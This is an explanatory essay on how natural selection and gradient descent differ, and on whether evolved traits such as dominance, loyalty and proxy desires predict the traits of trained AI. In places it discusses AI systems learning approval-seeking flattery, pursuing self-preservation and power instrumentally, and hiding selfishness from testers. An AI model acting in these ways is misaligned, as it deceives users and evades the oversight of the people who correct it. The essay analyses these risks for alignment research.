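# Differences between natural selection and gradient descent, and what they imply for predicting AI traits from evolved ones

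## What the two processes are, and how traits are inferred from one to the other

Natural selection is the process that shaped the bodies and brains of living things. Gradient descent is the procedure engineers use to train nearly all modern artificial intelligence (AI), including the large language models behind chatbots. Each builds a capable system through very many small changes, without anyone designing the parts. Humans are the clearest example of general intelligence produced this way, so people trying to predict what advanced AI systems will want often start from what evolution led humans to want.

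Trait transfer means inferring that a trained system will have a trait because evolved organisms have it. For example, some people infer that AI will seek power because primates do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who rely on the comparison between evolution and training throughout their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), infer that AI will end up with desires its makers never intended, much as humans ended up with a craving for sugar. Critics reply with structural disanalogies, which are differences in how natural selection and gradient descent work rather than in what they are applied to. One structural disanalogy is that a genome holds far less information than a large language model. The fact that human ancestors hunted and gathered while language models read text is only a difference in application.

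### Natural selection

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, which Arthur (2026) quotes in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* as a generally accepted summary. Individuals in a population differ (variation), some of the differences affect how well individuals survive and reproduce (differential reproduction), and offspring resemble their parents in those respects (heredity). When all three hold, the population shifts over generations toward the variants that reproduce more.

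Arthur illustrates this with the beaks of finches. Let *p* be the share of birds with long beaks, and suppose that long-beaked birds leave 1 + *s* offspring for every one that short-beaked birds leave. In one generation the share changes by

Δp = s·p·(1 − p) / (1 + s·p)

If long beaks give a 10 percent advantage (*s* = 0.1) and 1 percent of the birds have them, that share rises by only about 0.1 percentage points in a generation. At 50 percent, it rises by about 2.4 points. Near 100 percent, the gain shrinks again because few short-beaked birds remain to displace. The formula includes all three conditions. The share doesn't change if every bird has the same beak, because *p*(1 − *p*) is then zero, or if beaks make no difference to reproduction, because *s* is then zero. The formula also assumes heredity, meaning that long-beaked parents have long-beaked chicks. Without heredity, the share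 would fluctuate instead of rising steadily.

New variants arise from mutation and from the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, whether or not they help. Selection ultimately favours inclusive fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting its effect on relatives who share them. An animal that dies saving several siblings can therefore still spread its genes. Behaviour matters only through its effects on reproduction, so two animals that behave identically all their lives leave the same number of descendants, even if their motives differ.

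### Gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters or weights. To train one, engineers choose a measure of error, the loss, and then apply one rule over and over:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Subtracting the gradient from the weights moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

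Suppose a model has a single weight *w* and predicts *w* times its input. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and the loss is the squared error. With *w* = 1, the prediction is 2, which is 4 too low, so the loss is 16. The gradient of the loss with respect to *w* is −16. Gradient descent multiplies this by a step size, here 0.05, and subtracts the result from *w*, which raises *w* to 1.8. The prediction rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. Training a language model repeats these steps with a new batch of text each time, adjusting billions or trillions of weights at once.

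Gradient descent uses calculus to find which direction of change in each weight would be an improvement, so it doesn't need to try out rival models and discard the failures. Arthur still classes it as selection in a broad sense that requires neither a population nor reproduction, but grants that the gradient biases the variation, so it is not fully random. Some results also show that gradient descent and natural selection are mathematically equivalent under special assumptions.

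Large language models usually go through pretraining and then post-training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word or word-fragment across an enormous body of mostly human-written text, and its loss is high wherever it gave a low probability to what came next. Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Engineers train it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. RL still changes the weights by gradient steps, but the signal depends on what the model did instead of on a text it has to match. The weights normally stay fixed after training, but the model can still adapt to what it reads in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

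Training and evolution both involve an outer process that shapes an inner one. Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), gives the example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The outer process is the learning algorithm, which edits the player. The inner process is the player, which takes in pixels and outputs moves. On the usual mapping, natural selection and gradient descent are the outer processes, and the brain and the trained model are the inner ones. Byrnes prefers to map the genome to the programmers' code, learning within a lifetime to training, and the way an adult thinks and acts to the trained model. Evolution then corresponds to the programmers. The choice of mapping matters because a feature of evolution that gradient descent lacks may have a counterpart in the programmers' work, and a feature of gradient descent that evolution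 lacks may be present in the brain's learning.

On the usual mapping, four structural differences carry most of the debate:

- Natural selection acts on a population of individuals that compete and breed with one another, while gradient descent revises one model in a single line of successive versions.
- Natural selection changes genes that build a brain, which then does its own learning, while gradient descent directly sets the parameters that hold what the model has learned.
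- Whatever natural selection passes on has to fit into a genome, which in humans comes to about 3 billion DNA bases or 750 megabytes, while gradient descent can store patterns across every parameter of the model.
- Natural selection responds to the outcome of a whole life, while gradient descent computes at every step how much each parameter contributed to the error.

### The form of the inference

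The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of an argument from analogy: two things are alike in certain known respects and one has a further feature, so the other has it too. This form permits many bad arguments. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but nobody should conclude that congruent line segments do too, because the shared rules have nothing to do with why swans flock.

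A serious case of trait transfer therefore needs a premise about causes. It runs:

1. Evolved organisms have trait T.
2. A feature F of the process that optimized them explains why they have T.
3. AI training shares F.
4. So trained AI systems will tend to have T.

The philosopher Paul Bartha, whose account the encyclopedia describes, sets two requirements for an analogical argument. First, the known similarities must be clearly connected, in the familiar case, to the feature being projected. Second, there must be no critical disanalogy, meaning no known difference in something on which that connection depends. **To block a trait inference, a critic must therefore find a difference that removes the F that explains T.** Other differences, however large, do not affect the argument.

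Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to arms in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of their book's online supplement. Biological arms have soft skin and blood vessels because of what evolution could easily build. A metal arm with an electric supply has no use for either, so someone who knew only biological arms would be wrong to expect them in a robot arm. Human arms have joints because a rigid limb has to bend somewhere to reach things. A rigid robot arm has to bend for the same reason, so the inference to joints is sound, even though the two arms differ just as much as in the first case.

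Quintin Pope sets the strictest version of the test in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden leap in an AI's abilities, and people who predict it cite the human leap from foraging to technology. Pope argues that if we understand the mechanism behind the human leap, and that mechanism does not apply to AI development, then evolution should play no part in the forecast, even as an illustration. He compares this to a carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because its managers fitted landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn next to nothing about their own cars from those explosions.

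The conditional seems right, but its first clause is hard to establish. We know why the cars blew up in the landmine example, but biologists are still choosing among explanations for many human traits, and several causes may have worked together. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves expect, in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, that at least one vital cause of human values remains undiscovered. This uncertainty weakens confident inferences from human traits to AI traits, since F might be something that AI training lacks. It also weakens confident claims that a particular difference blocks such an inference, since that difference might not affect the trait's real cause. And if either of two features would have produced the trait alone, the absence of one from AI training doesn't block the inference.

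Blocking the inference from evolved traits to AI traits removes one reason to expect T in AI systems, but T may still arise in another way. One possibility is instrumental convergence. Staying in operation and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system might pursue them even with no evolutionary history. Showing that evolution is no guide to an AI's drive for self-preservation doesn't answer this argument, which Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich set aside as a separate question in *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper on whether natural selection will make AI systems selfish.

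### Three traits for testing the inference

Three traits recur in the debate, and they make good tests because people fear some of them and hope for others.

**Seeking dominance.** The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate history, where intelligence helped individuals win social rank and so reproduce. They say AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct. Here F is competition among individuals for survival and mates, which training lacks. To show that competition is the cause, rather than intelligence, they point to other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males, who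 compete for mates, frequently fight. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the males sometimes fight over access to females. A few species are a small sample, but the contrast between the sexes supports the argument, since males and females of one species differ much more in how they compete for mates than in intelligence. The main reply accepts this explanation but disputes that AI lacks F. Dan Hendrycks, whose argument Boudry and Friederich examine, holds that AI systems competing in a market will themselves undergo natural selection.

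**Real friendship and honesty.** "Real" here means caring about a friend for the friend's own sake, and telling the truth even when a lie would help and nobody would find out. Yudkowsky and Soares offer several explanations of why humans are sometimes like this. Human ancestors needed allies. They could also predict one another by using their own brains as a template, because their brains were so alike. The machinery for imagining another person's state also affected their own feelings, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* gives a further explanation based on the small size of the genome. A few genes could not encode a complete guide to when lying is safe, and making creatures genuine friends was a simple way for genes to make them look like good friends.

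The authors present the story about brains as a guess and admit that the truth is probably more complicated. F therefore includes several things here, and each disanalogy may remove a different one. An AI in training does not start with a humanlike brain to use as a template, and its parameters have room for many separate rules about when to be honest. But the mathematics of gradient descent doesn't prevent engineers from training models in settings where the models need allies. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that proposal because they think the same setting with a different optimizer would produce a different result.

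Natural selection favoured whatever led to reproduction, yet humans mostly want proxies for it, such as sweet food and sex. They still want these where the link to reproduction has broken, as with junk food and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the case of sugar in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*. Human ancestors had to eat long before they could understand nutrition. Evolution could much more easily find genes that tied an existing reward system to the taste of sugar than genes that tied it to the concept of a healthy diet, and in the ancestral environment both led to much the same meals. The taste for sugar became a problem off-distribution, in situations unlike those in which it evolved.

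In this case, they say AI training does share the feature. Gradient descent also reinforces whatever inner mechanism most easily produces the wanted behaviour, and many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour during training. Their example is flattery. Training that rewards a chatbot for pleasing its users fits "do what helps the person" and "do what makes the person approve" equally well, and they argue that current models have learned something closer to the second. The textbook-style survey *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) similarly says that if any flexible model comes to pursue an objective of its own, that objective has to agree with the loss only on the training data. It cites humans and their evolved desires as the famous example.

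None of the four structural differences obviously removes this F, so proxy desires are the hardest of the three traits for critics to dismiss. But the explanation of the sweet tooth also relied on human ancestors being unable to represent the goal. A pretrained language model can use concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before anyone rewards it for either. The inference to AI is weaker than it looks if proxy desires arose largely from that inability, but it holds if they arose mostly because selection rewarded behaviour without regard to motive.

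Yudkowsky and Soares thus reject the inference from evolved traits to AI traits for friendship but accept it for proxy desires. This is consistent, because the two traits have different causes, and training may share one of those causes but not the other. It is harder to treat dominance and friendship differently, since both seem to owe much to living among rivals and allies of one's own species. If the fear of a domineering AI is dismissed because no AI has lived that way, the same reasoning undermines much of the evolutionary case for expecting a friendly one.

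## How far selection and gradient descent are mathematically the same

Under certain assumptions, a process that makes random changes and keeps the helpful ones, as natural selection does, moves on average in the same direction as gradient descent. If that held in general, a critic could not reject an inference from evolved traits to AI traits just by pointing out that training computes gradients and evolution does not. But living populations often break the assumptions, so it matters which of them the result depends on.

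### Random mutations that follow the gradient

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved the cleanest version of the result. Neuroevolution means training a neural network by mutating its weights, and they studied about the simplest form of it:

1. Add a small random number, from a bell curve centred on zero, to every weight.
2. Measure the loss again.
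3. Keep the new weights if the loss has not risen. Otherwise, go back to the old ones.
4. Repeat.

The procedure uses a single network rather than a population, and it never calculates a gradient. Yet as the mutations get smaller, the path of the weights approaches gradient descent plus random noise, which averages out over many runs.

Take a model with two weights and the loss w1² + 4·w2², starting at w1 = w2 = 1. The gradient there is (2, 8), so the loss is four times as sensitive to w2 as to w1. Let the mutations have a standard deviation of 0.01 in each weight. Every mutation has a part that runs along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles hardly affects the loss, so it has no influence on which mutations survive, and it averages to zero. The part along the gradient points uphill half the time, and the procedure then rejects the mutation, which counts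 as a step of zero. The downhill half survives. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average of the downhill half, with zeros for the rest, has length σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. So:

average step = −(σ/√(2π)) × gradient / (length of gradient)

= −0.00399 × (0.243, 0.970)

= (−0.00097, −0.0039)

The average step is four times as large in w2 as in w1, so it points straight down the gradient. Its length depends only on the size of the mutations. If the loss were 100 times as large everywhere, plain gradient descent would take a step 100 times as long, but the average step here would stay the same.

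In a single trial, the random scatter in each weight is around 0.007, which is larger than the average movement. Over 100 trials, the average downhill movement adds up to roughly 0.4, while the scatter grows only to about 0.07 because random steps partly cancel.

Whitelam and colleagues tested the theory on small networks that had to learn a sine curve. In a network with 90 weights, individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it, though the largest weights differed somewhat. In a deeper network with 7,489 parameters, averaging the mutated networks gave essentially the network that gradient descent had produced.

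They also analysed a looser rule, which sometimes accepts a mutation that raises the loss. The probability of acceptance is e^(−k × rise in loss), so a larger *k* makes the rule stricter. For small mutations, the average step is then −(kσ²/2) × gradient. This is ordinary gradient descent with a step size of kσ²/2, and doubling the gradient does double the step. With *k* = 1, the average step in the example would be (−0.0001, −0.0004).

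### From one network to a population

*Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) accepts this mathematics but argues that it is useless to biologists, because the acceptance rule comes from the physics of particles at a given temperature. Organisms are born, reproduce and die, and nothing restores the parent when a mutation is harmful.

Models with births and deaths give much the same result, however. In the simplest, a parent produces an exact copy and a slightly mutated copy, and one of the two becomes the next parent. The fitter copy is more likely to win but isn't certain to. If mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, the winning mutants differ from their parents, on average, in the direction that increases fitness fastest. The same reasoning applies to a large population if mutations are so rare that each one either spreads to everybody or dies out before the next appears.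 The mutant's chance of taking over the population then replaces its chance of beating one sibling.

Real populations carry many mutations at once. A more elaborate model accounts for this by assuming that genes mix freely, so each mutation spreads or disappears independently of the others, and the ones that spread add up to a step along the gradient. The model works only if the mutations are so small that none changes another's effect on fitness, and the population never splits into separate species.

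Grimmer derives a related result for populations that reproduce without sex, treating the genotype as a list of continuous numbers. If the genotypes in a lineage form a tight bell curve with variance *V*, then selection moves their average by

V × gradient of log fitness

The variance therefore acts as the step size. The descendants of a single individual start with no variance, so selection has no effect at first. Mutation then adds the same amount of variance in every generation, so on a steady slope the steps keep getting longer. Following only a random part of the lineage limits the variance but introduces random drift.

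Grimmer can divide the population into lineages, calculate each one separately and combine the results without error, because he assumes that a genotype's fitness doesn't depend on how common the other genotypes are. Fitness can still change between generations, as long as the population itself doesn't cause the change. For example, one generation of birds might hatch in a desert and the next in a swamp. Similarly, training uses a new batch of text at each step.

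### How genetic variation bends the path

Plain gradient descent applies one step size to every weight. Selection can only use the heritable variation that exists, and a population usually has more of it in some traits than in others. Quantitative genetics, the study of traits such as height that vary by degree, describes the consequences with the multivariate breeder's equation, also known as the Lande equation:

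Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ is the change in the population's average traits over one generation. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* defines the selection gradient β as how steeply the logarithm of mean fitness rises with the average of each trait. The diagonal entries of the genetic covariance matrix *G* give the heritable variation in each trait, and the other entries give how much the same genes make two traits vary together.

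To see what *G* does, suppose that two traits both average 1 and that log mean fitness is minus the loss from the earlier example. The selection gradient is then (−2, −8), so selection pushes both traits down, and trait 2 four times as hard. The response depends on *G* (the numbers share an arbitrary scale):

| Genetic variation | Change in trait 1 | Change in trait 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance 1 in both traits, no covariance | −2 | −8 |
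| Variance 1 in trait 1 and 1/16 in trait 2, no covariance | −2 | −0.5 |
| Variance 1 in both traits, covariance −0.5 | +2 | −7 |

With equal variances and no covariance, the population moves just as gradient descent would. When trait 2 has little variation, most of the change happens in trait 1, where it raises fitness less. With a negative covariance, trait 1 rises even though selection favours lowering it, because the genes that lower trait 2 also raise trait 1. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* separates a trait's change into a direct response to selection on that trait and an indirect response through the other trait. For trait 1 in this example, the direct response is −2 and the indirect response is +4. Mean fitness still increases, but the population follows a different path from gradient descent.

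*G* therefore scales the response to selection and deflects it from the direction of fastest improvement, as *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution* explains. There is some evidence of this in wild populations. *Population Divergence along a Genetic Line of Least Resistance* describes Dolph Schluter's work on three-spined sticklebacks, which suggested that populations beginning to diverge tend to evolve in the direction with the most genetic variation rather than the one that would improve fitness most.

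This difference between evolution and training is less sharp in practice, because engineers rarely use the plainest form of gradient descent. Adam, a popular variant, rescales the step separately for each weight. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) treats such rescalings and the covariance matrix as the same kind of mathematical object. In Frank's account, the main difference is that natural processes set the matrix in a population, while in machine learning people choose it or have an algorithm calculate it.

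The matrix still matters for predicting AI traits from evolved ones. An evolved trait may exist because it was genetically correlated with a useful one, even if it was itself useless or mildly harmful. Neural networks can also acquire by-products, since one weight affects many behaviours. But the equation gives no reason to expect training to link the same traits that human genes do.

### Whether to call it an equivalence

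Calling natural selection and gradient descent "mathematically equivalent" overstates the match, partly because their noise differs. When a model is trained on batches, the noise comes from the random choice of examples. Suppose half of the examples push two weights up together and the other half push both down by the same amount. The average gradient is zero for both weights, but most batches contain slightly more of one kind of example, so training moves the two weights up or down together, whereas random mutations would move them independently.

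Selection can produce linked noise too if conditions vary, as they do in Grimmer's model. A cold year might favour thick fur and small ears, and a warm year the reverse. So the mismatch applies to a model with constant conditions, but not necessarily to evolution in general.

The two processes can also differ in step size. In the model with a parent and a mutant, the number that effectively multiplies the gradient depends on how steep the slope is, whereas plain gradient descent uses the same number for every gradient. The forgiving acceptance rule removes this difference, so some form of selection can match gradient descent in this respect, though this doesn't show that selection in animals and plants does.

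The restriction to tiny mutations is more serious. If the mutation size in the two-weight example is 10 instead of 0.01, only about one mutation in 80 lowers the loss. The successful ones move the weights by about (−1, −1) on average, which is almost exactly the move that reaches the minimum at (0, 0). The gradient points in a different direction, four times as far along w2 as along w1. Large mutations sample the whole loss bowl, so the average successful mutation reflects its overall shape, whereas gradient descent uses only the slope at the current weights, however long its steps are. So selection with large mutations isn't just a noisier version of gradient descent, although with more weights, successful large mutations soon become too rare to be useful.

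Another objection is that the standard is too easy to meet. If mutations are tiny and equally likely in all directions, only the slope distinguishes one direction from another, so almost any method that favours lower loss nearby will follow the slope on average. By this standard, nearly every optimizer that doesn't calculate curvature is gradient descent. Yet engineers have good reasons to choose among these optimizers. For example, Adam often trains networks much faster than plain gradient descent, and the two can arrive at solutions with different properties.

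The objection succeeds against the broadest claims of unity, because we can't learn much about the products of any one process from a description that fits so many. Frank writes every update as a force multiplied by a rescaling, plus a bias and noise. The formula covers natural selection, gradient descent, Adam and the updating of beliefs by Bayes' rule, but he describes it at first as "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning*, go further and treat all evolution as learning that minimizes a loss.

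Arthur's broad category, cumulative selection, has the same limitation. It requires that a system's features vary, that some states last longer than others, and that each state resembles the ones just before it. In his example, randomly guessing the combination of a lock with 23 letter wheels would take about 10²⁵ years at one guess per second, but keeping each correct letter as it turns up cuts this to about ten minutes. Gradient descent qualifies because poor weights produce large gradients and soon change, while good weights produce small gradients and last. The roughly equal ratio of males to females in a population and the shape of a grove of cloned aspen trees also qualify. Neither has desires, so belonging to the category cannot by itself explain why an organism has a particular desire. Arthur compares the gradient's influence on variation to selective breeding, and says he includes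 neural networks mostly to stimulate ideas.

### Evolution strategies

Some training methods lie between natural selection and gradient descent. Evolution strategies (ES), for example, train a model by testing many random changes to its weights. In a typical version, a program makes many copies of the current model, adds different random numbers to the weights of each, and scores them all. It then averages the random changes, counting those that scored well more heavily, and moves the original model's weights in that direction. The program discards the copies and starts the next round from the updated model.

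ES needs only the final score of each variant, as natural selection does, but it revises a single model, as gradient descent does. On average, it follows the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the loss averaged over the random changes to the model. In the two-weight example, smoothing raises the whole bowl by a constant without changing its slopes, so ES follows the true gradient on average even when the random changes are large. On a rugged landscape, smoothing removes small bumps and dips, so the average direction can differ from that of the true gradient.

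The copies in ES only loosely resemble a biological population. They don't mate, fight or raise young, and in the version above one copy's score doesn't affect another's. Some versions also favor changes in directions that have worked before, whereas Grimmer stresses that biological mutation is not guided by the fitness landscape. ES can compete with gradient methods on some hard reinforcement-learning problems. Researchers have also applied it to language models, which lets them change the optimizer while keeping the task the same.

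### The assumptions behind the match

The result depends mostly on three assumptions: the landscape doesn't change in response to the population, the steps are small, and the population is a single lineage or behaves like one.

The landscape assumption fails whenever the value of a trait depends on what others are doing. When males are scarce, parents who have sons get more grandchildren, but this advantage disappears as sons become common, so the population has no fixed slope to climb. Real selection can therefore resemble gradient descent over a short period and still look quite different over a long one, when it is more like self-play, in which a game-playing program trains against copies of itself and each improvement makes its opponents stronger. Self-play also breaks the assumption, so the relevant contrast is sometimes between two training methods rather than between training and evolution.

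The assumption of a single lineage fails when a population spreads out. At a ridge with valleys on both sides, gradient descent goes down one side. A population's descendants can go down both and may become separate species. Small steps are a reasonable approximation for many mutations, but some mutations have large effects, and a gene's effect often depends on which other genes are present.

Even where all three assumptions hold, the theorems only compare two ways of changing the same set of parameters. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman cites the mathematical connection to support the view that gradient descent corresponds to evolution, and in-context learning to what a person learns in a lifetime. But two update rules can match exactly even when one adjusts a genome and the other adjusts a finished network.

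Of the three test traits, the mathematical match best supports predictions about proxy desires, because both processes build on whatever small changes improve the score now, regardless of later effects. It doesn't show which desire a trained system would end up with, because the gradient at one point doesn't determine which of several equally good mechanisms training will eventually reach. The match gives almost no support for predictions about dominance and friendship, because the proofs leave out rivals and allies whose behaviour changes which traits improve the score.

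## Traits that depend on a population of competitors

An animal's evolutionary success depends on other animals. Rivals compete with it for food, mates accept or refuse it, and relatives carry copies of its genes. Success is also relative, so a gene whose carriers average three surviving offspring spreads if other animals average two and becomes less common if they average four. A language model learning to predict a fixed body of text has no rivals, mates or relatives, and its loss on a page doesn't depend on whether other models exist.

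### How rivals determine the level of aggression

The Hawk-Dove game, which grew out of 1970s work by the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price, shows why aggression can persist in a population without taking it over. Two animals meet over a prize worth 2 units of reproductive success. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and if hurt it loses 10 units. A dove makes threats but runs from an attack. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 10, so each averages −4. When two doves meet, each wins half the time, so each averages 1.

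| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk's average payoff | −4 | 2 |
| Dove's average payoff | 0 | 1 |

If a share *p* of the population are hawks, a hawk's average payoff is 2 − 6p and a dove's is 1 − p. In a population of doves, a lone hawk gets 2 from every meeting while the doves get 1, so hawks spread. When half the animals are hawks, hawks average −1 and doves 0.5, so hawks decline. The payoffs are equal at p = 0.2, and selection pushes the population back toward 20 percent hawks from either side. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because a trait's advantage depends on how common it is.

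In the hawk-dove game, the stable share of hawks is the value of the prize divided by the harm from an injury, as long as the harm is greater. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2026), in *Serious Games*, apply the game to humans and AI and also expect a mixed equilibrium that depends on how harmful conflict is. But the game's payoffs are reproductive, so the prediction carries over to AI only if winning makes a system more likely to persist or spread.

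At the stable point every animal averages 0.8, less than the 1 they would all get in a population of doves. Selection doesn't lead to an all-dove population, because a lone hawk among doves would get more than 1.

Gradient descent on a fixed measure of success has no such balance point. Suppose a program plays hawk with probability *x*, and training adjusts *x* to raise the program's score. Against an opponent that plays hawk 10 percent of the time, a hawk averages 1.4 and a dove 0.9, so training raises *x* until the program always plays hawk. Against an opponent that plays hawk 30 percent of the time, a hawk averages 0.2 and a dove 0.7, so training lowers *x* until the program never does. Training doesn't settle at 20 percent in either case because the opponent doesn't react to what the program learns. Predicting a fixed text is even less like the animals' situation because it involves no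 contest.

### Relatives and partners

Populations also explain some of the traits people would like AI to have. The biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping others spreads when

r·b > c

Here *c* is the number of offspring the giver loses by helping, *b* is the number the receiver gains, and *r* is their relatedness, which measures how much more likely the receiver is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. Full siblings have an *r* of 1/2 and first cousins 1/8. If a bird gives up one chick so that its full sister can raise three more, the gene for helping becomes more common, because 1/2 × 3 is more than 1. The gene would become less common if the bird did the same for a first cousin, because 1/8 × 3 is less than 1.

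Reciprocity can support help between unrelated animals. A vampire bat that has fed well sometimes regurgitates blood for a hungry roost-mate, which may return the favour on another night. If each favour sets the giver back 1 unit and gives the receiver 3, two bats that keep trading favours each gain 2 per round. A bat that takes without giving gains 3 once, and then its partner stops helping. If *w* is the chance of another round, each cooperator can expect a total of 2/(1 − *w*), so cooperation beats cheating when *w* is above 1/3. The bats therefore need to meet often enough and to recognise each other.

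### Which traits need other individuals

| Evolved trait | What its usual explanation requires |
|---|---|
| Drive for dominance | Rivals who contest the same food or mates, usually more than once |
| Status-seeking | Others who rank individuals and treat the high-ranking ones better |
| Kin altruism | Relatives who carry copies of the same genes |
| Loyalty to friends | Partners who remember past favours |
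| Sexual display, such as a peacock's tail | Mates who choose by appearance |
| Perception | Surroundings that contain useful information |
| Planning | Problems that take several steps to solve |

Perception and planning are useful to any agent with problems to solve. Planning, for example, would help an animal find food even if it lived alone. The absence of a population of competitors is therefore no reason to doubt that trained systems will have these abilities. Rivals may still have affected how far the abilities developed in evolved animals, and some biologists think human intelligence grew partly because people had to outwit one another.

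Deception and self-preservation don't require a population of competitors. Deception needs somebody to fool, but not a rival of the same kind. A cuckoo's egg, for example, works because another bird fails to recognise it. If a game-playing program stops collecting points when its character dies, reinforcement learning will train it to keep the character alive, even if the game has no other players. Self-preservation and dominance therefore have different explanations, and an argument against expecting one in AI doesn't automatically apply to the other.

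### The argument that AI never evolved a drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he attributes history's megalomaniac despots to natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. He sees no reason to expect the same psychology in every intelligent system.

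Zador and LeCun similarly argue in Scientific American that an AI's intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it, because AI systems have no evolved instincts. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal achieve its goals but aren't the source of those goals.

Their elephant example fits a slightly different explanation. The females are also products of natural selection and also try to stay alive, so neither natural selection nor a survival instinct seems enough to produce a drive for dominance without contests like the males' fights over mates. This version of the argument still applies to a single model trained on a fixed loss, which involves no contests, but it doesn't apply to every system that "did not evolve", because an AI could face contests in some other way.

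Zador and LeCun make a weaker argument when they say that dominance-seeking is more closely linked to testosterone than to intelligence. Testosterone helps produce the behaviour in mammals, but the behaviour evolved because of competition for mates. A neural network has no hormones, but it could learn to compete through some other mechanism if its training rewarded it for beating rivals.

The claim that AI will serve whatever goals people set is also too strong. Removing rivals removes one source of unwanted goals, but a model can still acquire a proxy desire. The absence of rivals also doesn't rebut the separate claim that almost any goal gives a reason to seek power. The argument gives equal reason to doubt some traits people would welcome, since Hamilton's rule and reciprocity don't favor devotion or loyalty in a model with no relatives or lasting partners.

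### Selection in the wild and selection by people

Boudry and Friederich think that asking whether AI "evolved" is too crude. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but they care about whether this selection resembles selection in the wild or domestication, in which people decide which individuals reproduce.

Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats populations as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In a typical animal population, offspring inherit only from their parents, most changes are small, and nobody foresees the results. AI developers copy ideas from competitors, replace whole designs at once and have some understanding of what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich put most weight on foresight in selection. For example, OpenAI's staff decided what to build and release as GPT-5, which did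 not emerge from slightly different copies of GPT-4 competing with other language models.

The Hawk-Dove game shows how much this can matter. Suppose a breeder cuts every hawk's payoff by 1.5. The animals still compete for prizes, but hawks can't spread, because even a lone hawk among doves now gets only 0.5 from each meeting, while the doves get 1.

On this view, Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. To show that AI undergoes selection, he uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which covers a breeder's choices as well as life in the wild. But his claim that selection usually produces selfish creatures is based on animals in the wild. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't show that breeders choose well. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that an army could breed AI for lethality, and such a system would be "domesticated" but unsafe.

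Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that understands what its selectors want and hides its selfishness from them. They reply that this AI would have to be selfish already, so the scenario doesn't explain where the selfishness came from. This answers the claim that selection creates selfishness, but not the worry that selfishness might arise some other way and then survive because testers miss it. Boudry and Friederich leave such scenarios open.

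### Rivals inside training

Engineers can put rivals back into training through self-play and other multi-agent methods, in which several learning programs affect one another's rewards. Suppose a program learns the Hawk-Dove game by playing copies of itself, and each copy is rewarded only for its own payoff. If a copy's opponent plays hawk with probability *q*, the slope of the copy's reward with respect to its own probability of playing hawk is 1 − 5*q*. Playing hawk slightly more often therefore raises the reward when *q* is below 20 percent and lowers it when *q* is above 20 percent. Since the opponent is a copy, *q* changes along with the program, and small gradient steps settle at 20 percent.

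This is the same level that natural selection reaches, so gradient descent can produce frequency-dependent traits. If the game and optimizer stay the same but the reward becomes the average payoff of both copies, it equals 1 − 5x², and gradient steps reduce aggression to zero.

Engineers can even imitate kinship. Suppose each program's reward is its own payoff plus *r* times its opponent's. The program then gains from helping whenever r·b is greater than c, which is Hamilton's rule with an *r* that the engineers choose. In the Hawk-Dove game, the level of aggression becomes

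x = (1 − r) / (5(1 + r))

Aggression falls from 20 percent to about 7 percent when *r* is 1/2, and disappears when *r* is 1. Repeated games between programs that remember their partners can similarly reward reciprocity.

Self-play with opposed rewards therefore recreates the actual condition that explains aggression, but only some of the conditions for a drive for dominance. Animals form hierarchies when they meet repeatedly and remember whom they have beaten, whereas a program may face a new opponent in every game and keep no memory of the last one. Competing for points in a game also doesn't necessarily give a program goals outside it. A general-purpose model that had competed for money, allies and influence in thousands of varied simulations would be much more concerning. Training it in the same simulations with shared rewards would give better grounds for expecting cooperation.

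### Selection by firms and users

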